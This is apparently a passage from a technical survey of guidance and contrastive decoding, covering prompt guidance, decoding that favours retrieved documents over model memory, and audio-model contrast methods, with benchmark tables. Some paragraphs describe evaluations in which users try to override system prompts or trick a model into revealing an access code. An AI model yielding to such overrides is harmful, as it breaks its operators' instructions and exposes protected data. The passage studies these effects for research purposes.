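Guidance usually makes a language model more confident. Sanchez and colleagues measured the entropy of next-token predictions on about 33,000 examples with Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Guidance lowered the average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7, close to the level of a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions. But the two models were confident about largely different tokens, so guidance did not simply reproduce the effect of that training. Guidance also changed the order of the most likely tokens, which lowering the temperature does not do.

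The extra confidence helps most when the answer depends on the prompt. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Guidance at γ = 1.5 raised accuracy on this test from 73.6 to 81.3 percent for LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in Meta's original LLaMA family, and from 79.1 to 84.0 percent for LLaMA-65B, the largest.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, all four LLaMA models lost 1.5 to 3.3 points of accuracy, while the much weaker GPT-2 models gained slightly. Emphasizing a question cannot supply a missing fact, but that doesn't explain this difference.

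The lower entropy can reduce the share of programming tasks a model solves when it gets many attempts. CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model, solved 11.0 percent of Python tasks on a single attempt without guidance and 11.8 percent at γ = 1.1. But with 100 attempts per task, the share it solved at least once fell from 22.0 to 20.1 percent. At γ = 2, the two rates dropped to 8.6 and 17.6 percent. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance and never solved with it. On those tasks, guidance locked in the error by making the model's usual wrong program more dominant.

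Sanchez and colleagues warn that stronger adherence to parts of a prompt may have unforeseen effects. They did not test guidance on malicious prompts, such as those that try to override a model's safety training, so they could not rule out risks.

### System prompts and a probability floor

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guidance helps models obey system prompts when user messages conflict with those prompts. They took 14 system prompts from real assistants and wrote 239 user messages, some compatible with the instructions and some in conflict with them. In another 504 cases, they tried to distract the model with up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. They also adapted three existing tests, which check whether a model follows rules in games and security scenarios, protects an access code from users who try to trick it, and meets precise requirements for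 the form of an answer.

For the reference prediction, they left out the system prompt or, in some runs on the rules test, only its detailed rules. They also added a *plausibility threshold* from contrastive decoding, which excludes tokens to which the main model gives too low a probability. In the original version of that rule, a threshold of 0.1 excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

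A floor can keep guidance from favoring a nonsensical token. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 0.6 with the system prompt and 0.5 without it, while a nonsensical one has 0.001 and 0.00001. At γ = 3, their unnormalized scores are 0.6³/0.5² = 0.86 and 0.001³/0.00001² = 10, so the nonsensical token scores higher. The floor removes it because 0.001 is far below a tenth of 0.6. In practice, Mu and colleagues found that the floor brought only modest gains.

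The table gives pass rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after Mu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of good and bad responses to system prompts.

| Test | Original | Original, guided | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written messages | 47.3 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Distracting examples | 61.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Rules in games and security | 54.9 | 64.0 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
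| Access code | 55.5 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Form of the answer | 66.2 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

Guidance added 5.5 to 16.9 points to the original model but only 1.2 to 3.4 points to the fine-tuned one. These gains are somewhat overstated, since the guided results use the strongest setting for each test. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts. Fine-tuning may strengthen the same mechanisms, which would leave guidance less to add.

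### When the model misreads the prompt

Guidance strengthens adherence to the prompt as the model has interpreted it. In the meeting example, nothing favors Friday over Monday without the request. If the reference prediction, which is made without the request, rates all the answers equally, guidance reduces to sharpening, and at γ = 3 the odds of Friday over Monday rise from 1.7:1 to 4.6:1. The reference prediction cannot contain a misreading of a prompt it was made without, so only the main model makes the error, and guidance multiplies it by γ.

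A negative prompt could correct the mistake by stating the unwanted reading, for example that "forward" means "later". The reference would then give Friday a higher probability than the main model does. But a developer who can anticipate the misreading can also write a clearer prompt.

An assistant that may discuss only billing, for instance, might wrongly treat a question about a refund as off-topic, and guidance would then strengthen its tendency to refuse. The tests by Mu and colleagues provide little evidence about this problem, because most of the instructions they use have clear right and wrong answers.

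### Six fates of a guided prompt

Guidance may matter for only part of the writing process. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) studied this in masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order. Once they fill a blank with a token, they normally cannot change it. The main experiments used LLaDA-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 200 prompts in each of 13 tasks.

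For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues recorded one guided run and stopped it at seven points between 5 and 60 percent of the way through. From each point they completed the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without it. The prompt stayed in place both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of amplifying it. They then sorted the prompts into six fates:

- *Already settled*: the model succeeds without guidance.
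- *Handed off*: guidance helps at first, but the model can later finish without it. From the handoff point on, at least 90 percent of unguided completions succeed, and guided ones do at most 10 points better.
- *Still dependent*: the model still needs guidance at the last point tested.
- *Redundant*: this rare group appears to contain prompts for which guidance was safe to drop but had never helped measurably.
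- *Harmed*: guidance lowers the chance of success.
- *Failed*: the model doesn't reach the required success rate with or without guidance.

One task was to write a text containing three given words. The table shows how many of the task's 200 prompts had each outcome, and the average success rate with guidance throughout. Without guidance, the success rate was 69 percent.

| γ | Settled | Handed off | Dependent | Redundant | Harmed | Failed | Success |
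|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69 | 70 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 86% |
| 2 | 63 | 62 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 56 | 77% |
| 2.5 | 59 | 74 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 48 | 81% |
| 3 | 62 | 78 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 51 | 84% |
| 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 57 | 78% |
| 4 | 76 | 54 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 74% |
| 4.5 | 72 | 62 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 62 | 79% |
| 5 | 69 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 64 | 77% |

The number of failed prompts was lowest at the smallest guidance weight, with 38, and rose to 64 at the largest. Resampling the completions moved some counts by as many as 11, so differences of a few prompts are weak evidence, but the overall rise is larger than that. These are net counts, so stronger guidance may have fixed some prompts while causing more to fail. A prompt counted as failed can still succeed on some attempts, which is why the average success rate can be 84 percent when a quarter of the prompts have failed.

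The pattern depends on the task. With the instruction to avoid commas, failures fell from 57 at γ = 1.5 to 14 at γ = 5. With the instruction to use a keyword a certain number of times, harmed prompts rose from 0 to 44 over the same range. Strong guidance also made text less natural. In the three-word task, *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 32 to 124.

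### How early the outcome is settled

In the three-word task, the median handoff came between 22 and 45 percent of the way through, depending on the weight. In a related keyword test, 70 percent of the positions were still blank at the median handoff. The model had settled whether it would satisfy the instruction well before choosing most of the words.

Zhou and colleagues then turned guidance off at each prompt's own handoff point. Average success did not fall by more than their margin of 3 points on any of the 13 tasks, and it rose from 66.6 to 70.8 percent on a task that required positive text. These averages include prompts with no handoff, for which the two procedures are identical. For the prompts that did have a handoff, the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points on five of twelve tasks.

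An early outcome doesn't have to depend on one particular word. In 100 successful runs, Zhou and colleagues replaced a required keyword with another token halfway through. The model couldn't restore the keyword at that position, but it wrote it somewhere else in 96 percent of guided completions and 92 percent of unguided ones.

Their mathematics describes when a single guided step helps. For each possible next token, let d be its log-probability with the prompt minus its log-probability without it. Let s be the chance that the model, having written that token, goes on to succeed without further guidance. For weights just above 1, guidance changes the chance of success by approximately

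(γ − 1) · Cov(d, s),

where the covariance is positive if the tokens that guidance favours also tend to lead to success. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, with s = 0.8 and 0.4 and d = 0.5 and −0.5. The covariance is 0.1, so γ = 1.1 raises the chance of success from 60 to about 61 percent. If the values of d are swapped, as they might be when the model has misread the prompt, guidance lowers it to about 59 percent. When every token leads to the same chance of success, guidance has no effect.

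This formula doesn't yet explain most of the benefit of guidance. At many steps, the predictions with and without the prompt led to the same choice, so guidance had nothing to amplify. When Zhou and colleagues applied guidance only at the steps where they had detected a benefit, they recovered about 18 percent of the total gain on keyword tasks.

### Masking doubtful tokens

Guidance can also focus on positions where a model has low confidence. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds a new reference at every step of a masked diffusion model. The model first makes its ordinary prediction, and the method measures confidence at each filled position as the highest probability the model gives to any token there. The method then copies the text, masks the 70 percent of filled positions with the lowest confidence, and uses the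 model's prediction from this copy as the reference.

On graduate-level science questions, LLaDA scored 26.1 percent without guidance, 29.4 percent with standard guidance and 33.3 percent with the adaptive version. On Sudoku puzzles, it scored 35.0, 34.0 and 42.0 percent, respectively. Gains elsewhere were often smaller, and a second model, Dream-7B, improved by only 0.2 points on the graduate-level questions. Accuracy also varied with the share of tokens masked. On another set of science questions, it peaked at 47.8 percent with 70 percent masked and fell to 46.0 percent with 90 percent masked.

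Li and colleagues describe the masking as a way to make the model reconsider doubtful tokens, but it removes those tokens only from the reference. They stay in the actual text, so the contrast amplifies their influence on the blanks that remain. This can make the rest of the answer more consistent with a doubtful token that is right, but it may also lead the model to build the rest around one that is wrong.

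Zhou and colleagues tested a more direct remedy on 396 prompts whose runs had gone wrong. They blanked out filled positions in the text and let the model fill them again with guidance. Reopening three positions early in the run raised success from 36.9 to 54.5 percent where the text had once been on course, and from 9.1 to 24.3 percent where it never had been. The choice of positions made little difference. Two of their rules for choosing a single position to reopen agreed only 14 to 36 percent of the time, but recovered about the same number of runs.

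## Decoding that favours a supplied document over the model's memory

Developers often give a language model a document to answer from, such as a web page retrieved for the question, because what the model learned in training may be incomplete or out of date. The model doesn't always follow the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered that Argentina had won two. Their remedy, *context-aware decoding*, works like prompt guidance, except that the reference prediction leaves out only the document and keeps the question. If p_doc is the next-token distribution with the document and p_mem the distribution without it, the new distribution q is proportional to

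p_doc · (p_doc / p_mem)^α.

This decoding method uses the usual contrast formula with a guidance weight of γ = 1 + α. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the document conflicts with the model's memory.

Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8, "three" 0.1 and "four" 0.1 without the document, and the document changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding still produces "two". With α = 1, the scores are 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31, 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1, so "three" becomes the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.80 after rescaling.

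Now suppose that a newer model, trained after the 2022 final, receives a document that falsely credits Argentina with a fourth title. Without the document, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "four" 0.1. With the document, it gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The same calculation raises "four" to 0.80, although ordinary decoding would have answered correctly. The probabilities are the same in both cases and only the answer labels differ, so no rule based only on the probabilities can get both questions right.

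The standard test of this method is NQ-Swap. It pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them, then replaces the answer in each passage with a random name of the same type. The replacement counts as the correct answer, so a high score means that the model repeats false statements from documents. The test is useful only as a stand-in for cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. With the original passages, the model's accuracy rose from 23.8 to 34.0 percent, but two FLAN-T5 models, whose training had included these questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points.

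### Matching the strength to the conflict

A fixed α can hurt performance badly when the document and the model's memory already agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured this in *ADACAD*. They had Llama-3-70B answer 500 questions, then replaced the real answers in the passages with the model's own. Greedy decoding then scored 88.2 percent and context-aware decoding 64.0 percent. They describe the drop as about 24 percent, but it is 24.2 percentage points, a relative drop of 27 percent.

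Context-aware decoding reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much when the document agreed with the model's memory as when the two conflicted. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.57 with agreement and 0.56 with conflict, where 1 would mean no change. This much reordering is unexpected with agreement, which should make p_doc and p_mem nearly equal and leave nothing to amplify.

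AdaCAD recalculates α at every token using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. When the document and the model's memory agreed, AdaCAD scored 86.4 percent, close to greedy decoding. On NQ-Swap it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 51.6 for greedy decoding and 79.6 for the fixed α.

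AdaCAD can do worse than the fixed strength, as the World Cup example shows. The divergence is 0.09, which gives γ = 1.09, but "three" overtakes "two" only at γ = 1.12.

The full experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They covered six question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, NQ-Swap, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP, which asks about tables) and three summarization datasets (CNN-DM, XSum and TofuEval). Wang and colleagues compared AdaCAD with greedy decoding, fixed-strength context-aware decoding, COIECD, described below, and ConfCD, which sets α from the model's confidence. Across the base models and question-answering datasets, AdaCAD averaged 2.4 points more than greedy decoding and 14.2 more than fixed-strength decoding. The second figure overstates AdaCAD's advantage, because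 the fixed strength came from earlier tuning on NQ-Swap. When Wang and colleagues tuned it separately for each of the other five datasets, fixed-strength decoding with Llama-3-8B averaged only 3.4 points less than AdaCAD.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in the two distributions, so it can show how much the document and the model's memory disagree, but not which is right. AdaCAD always favours the document when the two disagree, because γ never falls below 1.

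Another way to limit the damage is to change an answer only when the passage doesn't appear to support it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tested six newer instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points over ordinary sampling on passages with altered facts but lost 2.1 on ordinary passages, mostly because it changed answers that the passage already supported. Their procedure keeps an answer if its words occur in the passage and otherwise tries up to two contrastive replacements. It gained 12.5 points on the altered passages and 2.3 on the ordinary ones, where it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. The check assumes the passage is true, so it would also keep a false answer copied from a false document.

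### Other signals of conflict

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, a method that looks for conflict in individual tokens. In text a model would naturally write, each token is about as surprising as the model's entropy predicts, so COIECD compares each candidate token's surprise given the document, −log p_doc, with the entropy of p_mem. The token keeps its ordinary probability given the document if the two values are close, and gets the full contrast at γ = 2 if they are far apart.

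With Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, COIECD scored 72.4 percent on questions where the document didn't conflict with the model's memory, compared with 73.1 for ordinary decoding and 67.5 for context-aware decoding. On questions with a conflict, it gained 1.4 points. That gain disappeared (16.84 against 16.80 percent) when the passages came from a real search system and the model couldn't answer the questions from memory.

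*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines three signals: the Rényi divergence, set to be more sensitive to differences among unlikely tokens; how much the document lowers the entropy; and the gap between the two most likely tokens once the model has the document. The paper reports 80.8 percent on NQ-Swap and 86.6 percent with agreement for Llama-3-70B, better than AdaCAD on both.

It is unclear what produced these results. The published formula is a weighted mixture of p_mem and p_doc, and a mixture can't favour the document's answer over the remembered one more strongly than p_doc does. Yet the NQ-Swap score is 29 points above greedy decoding with the document. The formula also gives the document less weight as conflict rises, the opposite of what the text describes. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public code fixes the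 mixing weight at 0.5 and adds a separate contrast term, for a total guidance weight of 1.5. In that paper's tests on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, CoCoA scored 9 points below greedy decoding, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues had reported a score almost 5 points above it.

The method in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, can reduce a document's influence. It sets the guidance weight to

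H_mem / (H_mem + H_doc),

where H_mem and H_doc are the entropies without and with the document. A passage that makes the model more certain gets a weight above one half, and one that makes it less certain gets a weight below one half. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 42.1 percent when the retrieved passage was noisy, and from 87.4 to 88.0 when it was a good one. On Natural Questions, the gain of 5.5 points on noisy passages came with a loss of 4.7 on good ones.

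Kim and colleagues also checked whether the weight separates good passages from noisy ones. In pairs with one of each, the good passage had the higher weight at the first token 73 to 80 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. But the noisy passages went with questions the model could answer from memory and the good ones with questions it couldn't, so the weight may partly have reflected whether the model knew the answer. On NQ-Swap, the method followed the altered passages about as often as ordinary decoding did. A false passage that states a clear answer can make a model more certain, whereas an irrelevant one tends to leave it unsure.

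### Correction, resistance and agreement

Jiang and colleagues put the earlier methods into one formula,

q ∝ p_mem^(1−γ) · p_doc^γ.

This is the same contrast formula, extended to weights below 1. At γ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and values between 0 and 1 mix the two predictions. The table shows how the formula applies to each method, including *Adaptive Regime Routing* (ARR), a new method from Jiang and colleagues.

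| Method | What sets the weight | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Fixed in advance | 1.5 or 2 |
| AdaCAD | Divergence between the predictions | 1 to 2 |
| COIECD | Surprise of each token | 1 or 2 |
| CoCoA | Divergence, entropy change, gap between top tokens | 0 to 1 as published, 1.5 in code |
| Kim and colleagues | Ratio of entropies | 0 to 1 |
| ARR | Divergence and comparison of confidence | 0 to 2 |

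Under this formula, the log-odds between any two answers are linear in γ. If memory favours one answer and the prediction with the document favours the other, the log-odds cross zero between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so raising γ above 1 only widens the lead of the document's answer. When the document is false, this locks in the error. In the World Cup example, the model still prefers "two" after reading the document, so the crossing comes later, at γ = 1.12. Context-aware decoding was meant for cases like this, which the token-level analysis of Jiang and colleagues doesn't cover.

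To test both directions of conflict, they built a collection of 6,471 facts and asked each model three versions of a question about each fact, without a document. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three right, as wrongly remembered if it missed all three, and dropped the rest. They then tested 400 questions in each of three states:

- *Correction*: the memory is wrong and the document is right.
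- *Resistance*: the memory is right and the document is false, for example a passage calling John Adams the first US president.
- *Agreement*: both are right.

At each token, ARR compares the highest probability in p_doc with the highest in p_mem. If the model is more confident with the document, γ is 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the divergence. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for base models, first with greedy decoding and then with ARR. The last column shows how the models answered the resistance questions without a document.

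| Model | Correction | Agreement | Resistance | Resistance questions, no document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 94.3 |

Context-aware decoding at α = 1 never scored above 0.75 percent in the resistance state. It also did badly when the document was right, partly because strong contrast changes where an answer stops. Qwen cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Llama-3-8B gave the right name but then kept copying the passage. Exact matching counts both as failures, so the low scores overstate how often the model chose the wrong fact.

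### How well confidence identifies a false document

ARR's comparison of confidence gives some information about which side to trust. With Llama-3-8B, a fixed weight of 0.75 gave 70.5 percent in the correction state and 17.8 percent in the resistance state, and a weight of 0.5 gave 40.8 and 42.5. ARR gave 75.0 and 33.3, a better combination than either. Checking only whether the two predictions differed in their most likely token was barely better than chance at telling when to trust the document.

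But the comparison measures how confident the model is in its remembered answer, and a model can be as confident in an outdated answer as in a true one. In both World Cup cases the top probability is 0.8 without the document and 0.5 with it, so ARR sets γ to 0.91 and moves toward memory. This favours the remembered answer both when it is the correct "three" and the document is false, and when it is the outdated "two" and the document is true. ARR works to the extent that models are less confident in wrong memories than in correct ones.

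Jiang and colleagues chose the resistance questions because the models could answer them, and ignoring the document would have given 72 to 94 percent accuracy. ARR reached 16 to 33 percent, so the false document still prevented a correct answer in most cases. Relying more on memory also lowered accuracy when the document was right. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4 to 48.4 percent on Natural Questions, and the instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B lost 17.8 points in the correction state while gaining 10.5 in the resistance state.

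The tests also leave out questions where both the model's memory and the document are wrong, which give the model the least to go on. If the model knows little about a subject, a clearly written false document will raise its confidence just as a true one would. More elaborate internal signals don't remove this problem. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), for example, predicts conflict from attention maps, but the aim is still to make the model follow the document. Distinguishing a false document from a true correction in such cases requires evidence from outside the two predictions, such as the source's reliability or what other documents say. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ARR uses neither.

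## Contrastive decoding in audio models

Audio-language models answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Like text models that ignore a document, they sometimes give the answer that their training makes likely instead of the one the recording supports. For example, a model may report a siren in a street scene that has none. Engineers can reduce this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the recording, then favoring words that the recording makes more likely. This technique grew out of *contrastive decoding*, which compared two text models of different sizes.

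### An expert, an amateur and a plausibility constraint

Large language models tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely continuation, and small models do so even more. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used this difference to improve long passages of text. They called the large model the *expert* and the small one, which supplies the reference prediction, the *amateur*. They scored each possible next token by

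log p_expert − log p_amateur.

This is the limit of the usual contrast formula. As the guidance weight γ grows, the order of the tokens depends more on this difference and less on the expert's own ranking.

Used alone, the score can be high for nonsensical tokens, as can also happen with prompt guidance when there is no probability floor. It can also be too low for obvious tokens. For example, both models gave the second half of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero and the correct continuation scored poorly.

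The *plausibility constraint*, the original form of that floor, fixes both problems. With the floor at a tenth of the top token's probability, the rest of "unicorn" is the only candidate left. Any token to which the expert gives more than about 91 percent probability is chosen automatically, because all the others together have less than a tenth of its probability. The constraint therefore also preserves confident mistakes: if the expert gives a wrong token 95 percent, no choice of amateur can change the output at that step.

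Human raters found the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the more likely tokens. The expert models were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-13B.

### Choosing what to push away from

The amateur should show the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. Li and colleagues had good results with the smallest model in the expert's family. They found that an n-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences, worked less well because it made too many of its own errors to reveal the expert's errors.

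An amateur can also be too capable. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) contrasted LLaMA-65B with LLaMA-7B, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 51.2 to 44.0 percent. They suggest that the smaller model already reasons fairly well, so contrasting against it also penalizes good reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the same amateur with LLaMA-33B raised the share of "I have no comment" answers from 38 to 63 percent. The prompt mentions that reply as an option, and the smaller model is worse at following instructions, so the contrast amplified the larger model's tendency to use it.

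DoLa instead takes the reference prediction from inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into scores for the next token. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives a preliminary prediction. At each step, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. For example, "Seattle" may seem plausible as the capital of Washington State at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the later ones, so the subtraction favours "Olympia".

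Across four sizes of LLaMA, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 points, and it raised LLaMA-65B's mathematics score to 54.0 percent. But it amplifies whatever the later layers add, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct misinformation learned in training. Asked about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA-33B replied that it had no comment, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide.

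Contrast can also be limited to steps where the model is uncertain. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply it only when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. To get the reference prediction, they temporarily append "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over eight runs, from 73.8 to 78.3 percent, a gain of between one and two problems. It changed the calculation for only 1.9 percent of tokens. Applying contrast only to the more confident tokens lowered average accuracy to 71.7 percent.

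It is less clear that the gains come from pushing away from errors. Appending an irrelevant word such as "apple" also helped, though less. One of the largest improvements, from 29 to 52 percent on graduate-level science questions, was in a model that had been repeating itself under greedy decoding. Any disturbance that broke the repetition might have helped.

With audio, engineers can choose what information to remove. Grace, Huo and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding*, tried 105 ways of altering the recording to make the reference. For questions about the order of sounds, playing the recording backwards worked best, because this destroys the order but keeps the sounds. Reversal raised the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio model, from 74.7 to 81.4 percent, while removing the recording raised it only to 76.7. For questions about whether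 a sound was present, removing the recording worked best with another model, Qwen2-Audio. Repeating a short piece of the clip made that model slightly worse than using no contrast. *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a recording blurred in time, so the contrast brings out brief sounds.

### Four references for three audio models

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines why contrastive decoding helps some audio models much more than others. It tests Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, all built around language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three audio models differ in how they connect sound to text. DeSTA2.5-Audio, for example, joins a speech-recognition encoder to Llama 3.1 through a small trained adapter.

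They made the reference prediction in four ways:

- *Audio removed*: the model sees only the question and the answer so far. This is audio-aware decoding, which Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, introduced using a silent recording.
- *Noise added*: the model receives a badly degraded recording. The method comes from work on images, where its gains are disputed.
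- *Told to ignore the audio*: the method of Yang and colleagues, with the words "Ignore Audio" appended at uncertain steps.
- *Earlier layer*: DoLa.

The first three methods used a guidance weight of 2, and DoLa used the plain difference. Lin and colleagues kept these settings fixed for every model and task, which makes the comparison fair, but the methods might do better with tuning.

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice. SAKURA has 500 questions each on recognizing animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each and require more reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

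| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Audio removed | Noise added | Told to ignore | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 67.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 45.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 51.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAU | 62.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
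| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAR | 48.1 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 |

Altering the recording worked better than the two methods borrowed from text models, but only Qwen2.5-Omni gained much. It improved most on emotions, where removing the audio from the reference raised accuracy from 22.6 to 52.0 percent. Audio Flamingo 3's MMAU score fell slightly with both altered recordings, though only the drop with added noise was statistically significant.

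### Which wrong answers contrast corrects

To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues sorted each model's wrong answers under greedy decoding into four categories. In the first, the model claims there is no audio. In the second, it cites specific evidence for a wrong answer, for example that the sound of water flowing around rocks indicates a river. In the third, it asserts a wrong answer without evidence, and in the fourth, it guesses openly or refuses to answer.

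Qwen2.5-Omni made all four kinds of error. Claims of missing audio accounted for 30.2 percent of its errors and guesses or refusals for 35.6 percent. The other two models each made mostly one kind. Reasoned answers made up 80.5 percent of DeSTA2.5-Audio's errors, and bare assertions made up 99.5 percent of Audio Flamingo 3's.

The *correction rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right with contrastive decoding. Averaged over the two methods that alter the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni's rates were 41.2 percent for claims of missing audio and 34.2 percent for guesses or refusals, but only 22.8 percent for reasoned errors and 19.1 percent for bare assertions. Rates were similarly low for the other models' main types of error, at 18.3 percent for DeSTA2.5-Audio's reasoned errors and 17.6 percent for Audio Flamingo 3's assertions. Qwen2.5-Omni's larger gain was therefore largely due to its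 making more of the errors that contrastive decoding corrects most often.

Some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. A refusal scores zero on a multiple-choice question, while a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so contrastive decoding can raise the score just by making the model answer. But guessing can't explain all of the corrections. On the gender questions, 70.7 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's claims of missing audio became correct answers, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing even with only two options.

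GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories. Six human experts checked 300 responses, and for Qwen2.5-Omni they agreed with GPT-4o about as well as with one another. The 93.5 percent raw agreement for Audio Flamingo 3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o put nearly all of this model's errors in one category. A rater who always chose that category would have agreed with GPT-4o even more often.

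The categories also describe how an answer is worded, which may differ from how confident the model was. If a model usually replies with a single option, its guesses will look like assertions. Audio Flamingo 3 was not prompted to reason step by step, so its profile may partly reflect a tendency to give short answers.

### Hesitant openings

The first word of an answer helps explain the pattern. When Qwen2.5-Omni ran without the recording, as the reference, "Hmm" was among its ten most likely first tokens more than 80 percent of the time, and "Sorry" more than 20 percent. Contrast makes these openings less likely, so if the main model was about to say "Sorry, I can't hear the audio", it may now start differently and go on to answer the question.

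This resembles the problem with greedy decoding, where a likely first token leads away from the best complete answer. The model may be able to identify the sound, but an apologetic opening makes a refusal the natural continuation.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-Omni with the audio removed from the reference. The table shows the average probability the reference assigned to the main model's first token, how often contrast changed that token, and how often the answer became correct when the token changed and when it did not.

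| Error under greedy decoding | Reference's probability for first token | First token changed | Corrected if changed | Corrected if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed no audio | 0.66 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Guessed or refused | 0.61 | 86.5% | 43.3% | 22.5% |
| Reasoned | 0.40 | 82.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Asserted without evidence | 0.16 | 56.2% | 24.6% | 14.1% |

When a model had wrongly claimed that audio was missing, contrastive decoding corrected the error more than five times as often if it changed the first token of the answer. The correction rate for reasoning errors was almost the same whether or not the first token changed, although it changed in 82 percent of cases. Answers with reasoning errors tend to begin with a neutral word, and replacing that word leaves the faulty argument in place.

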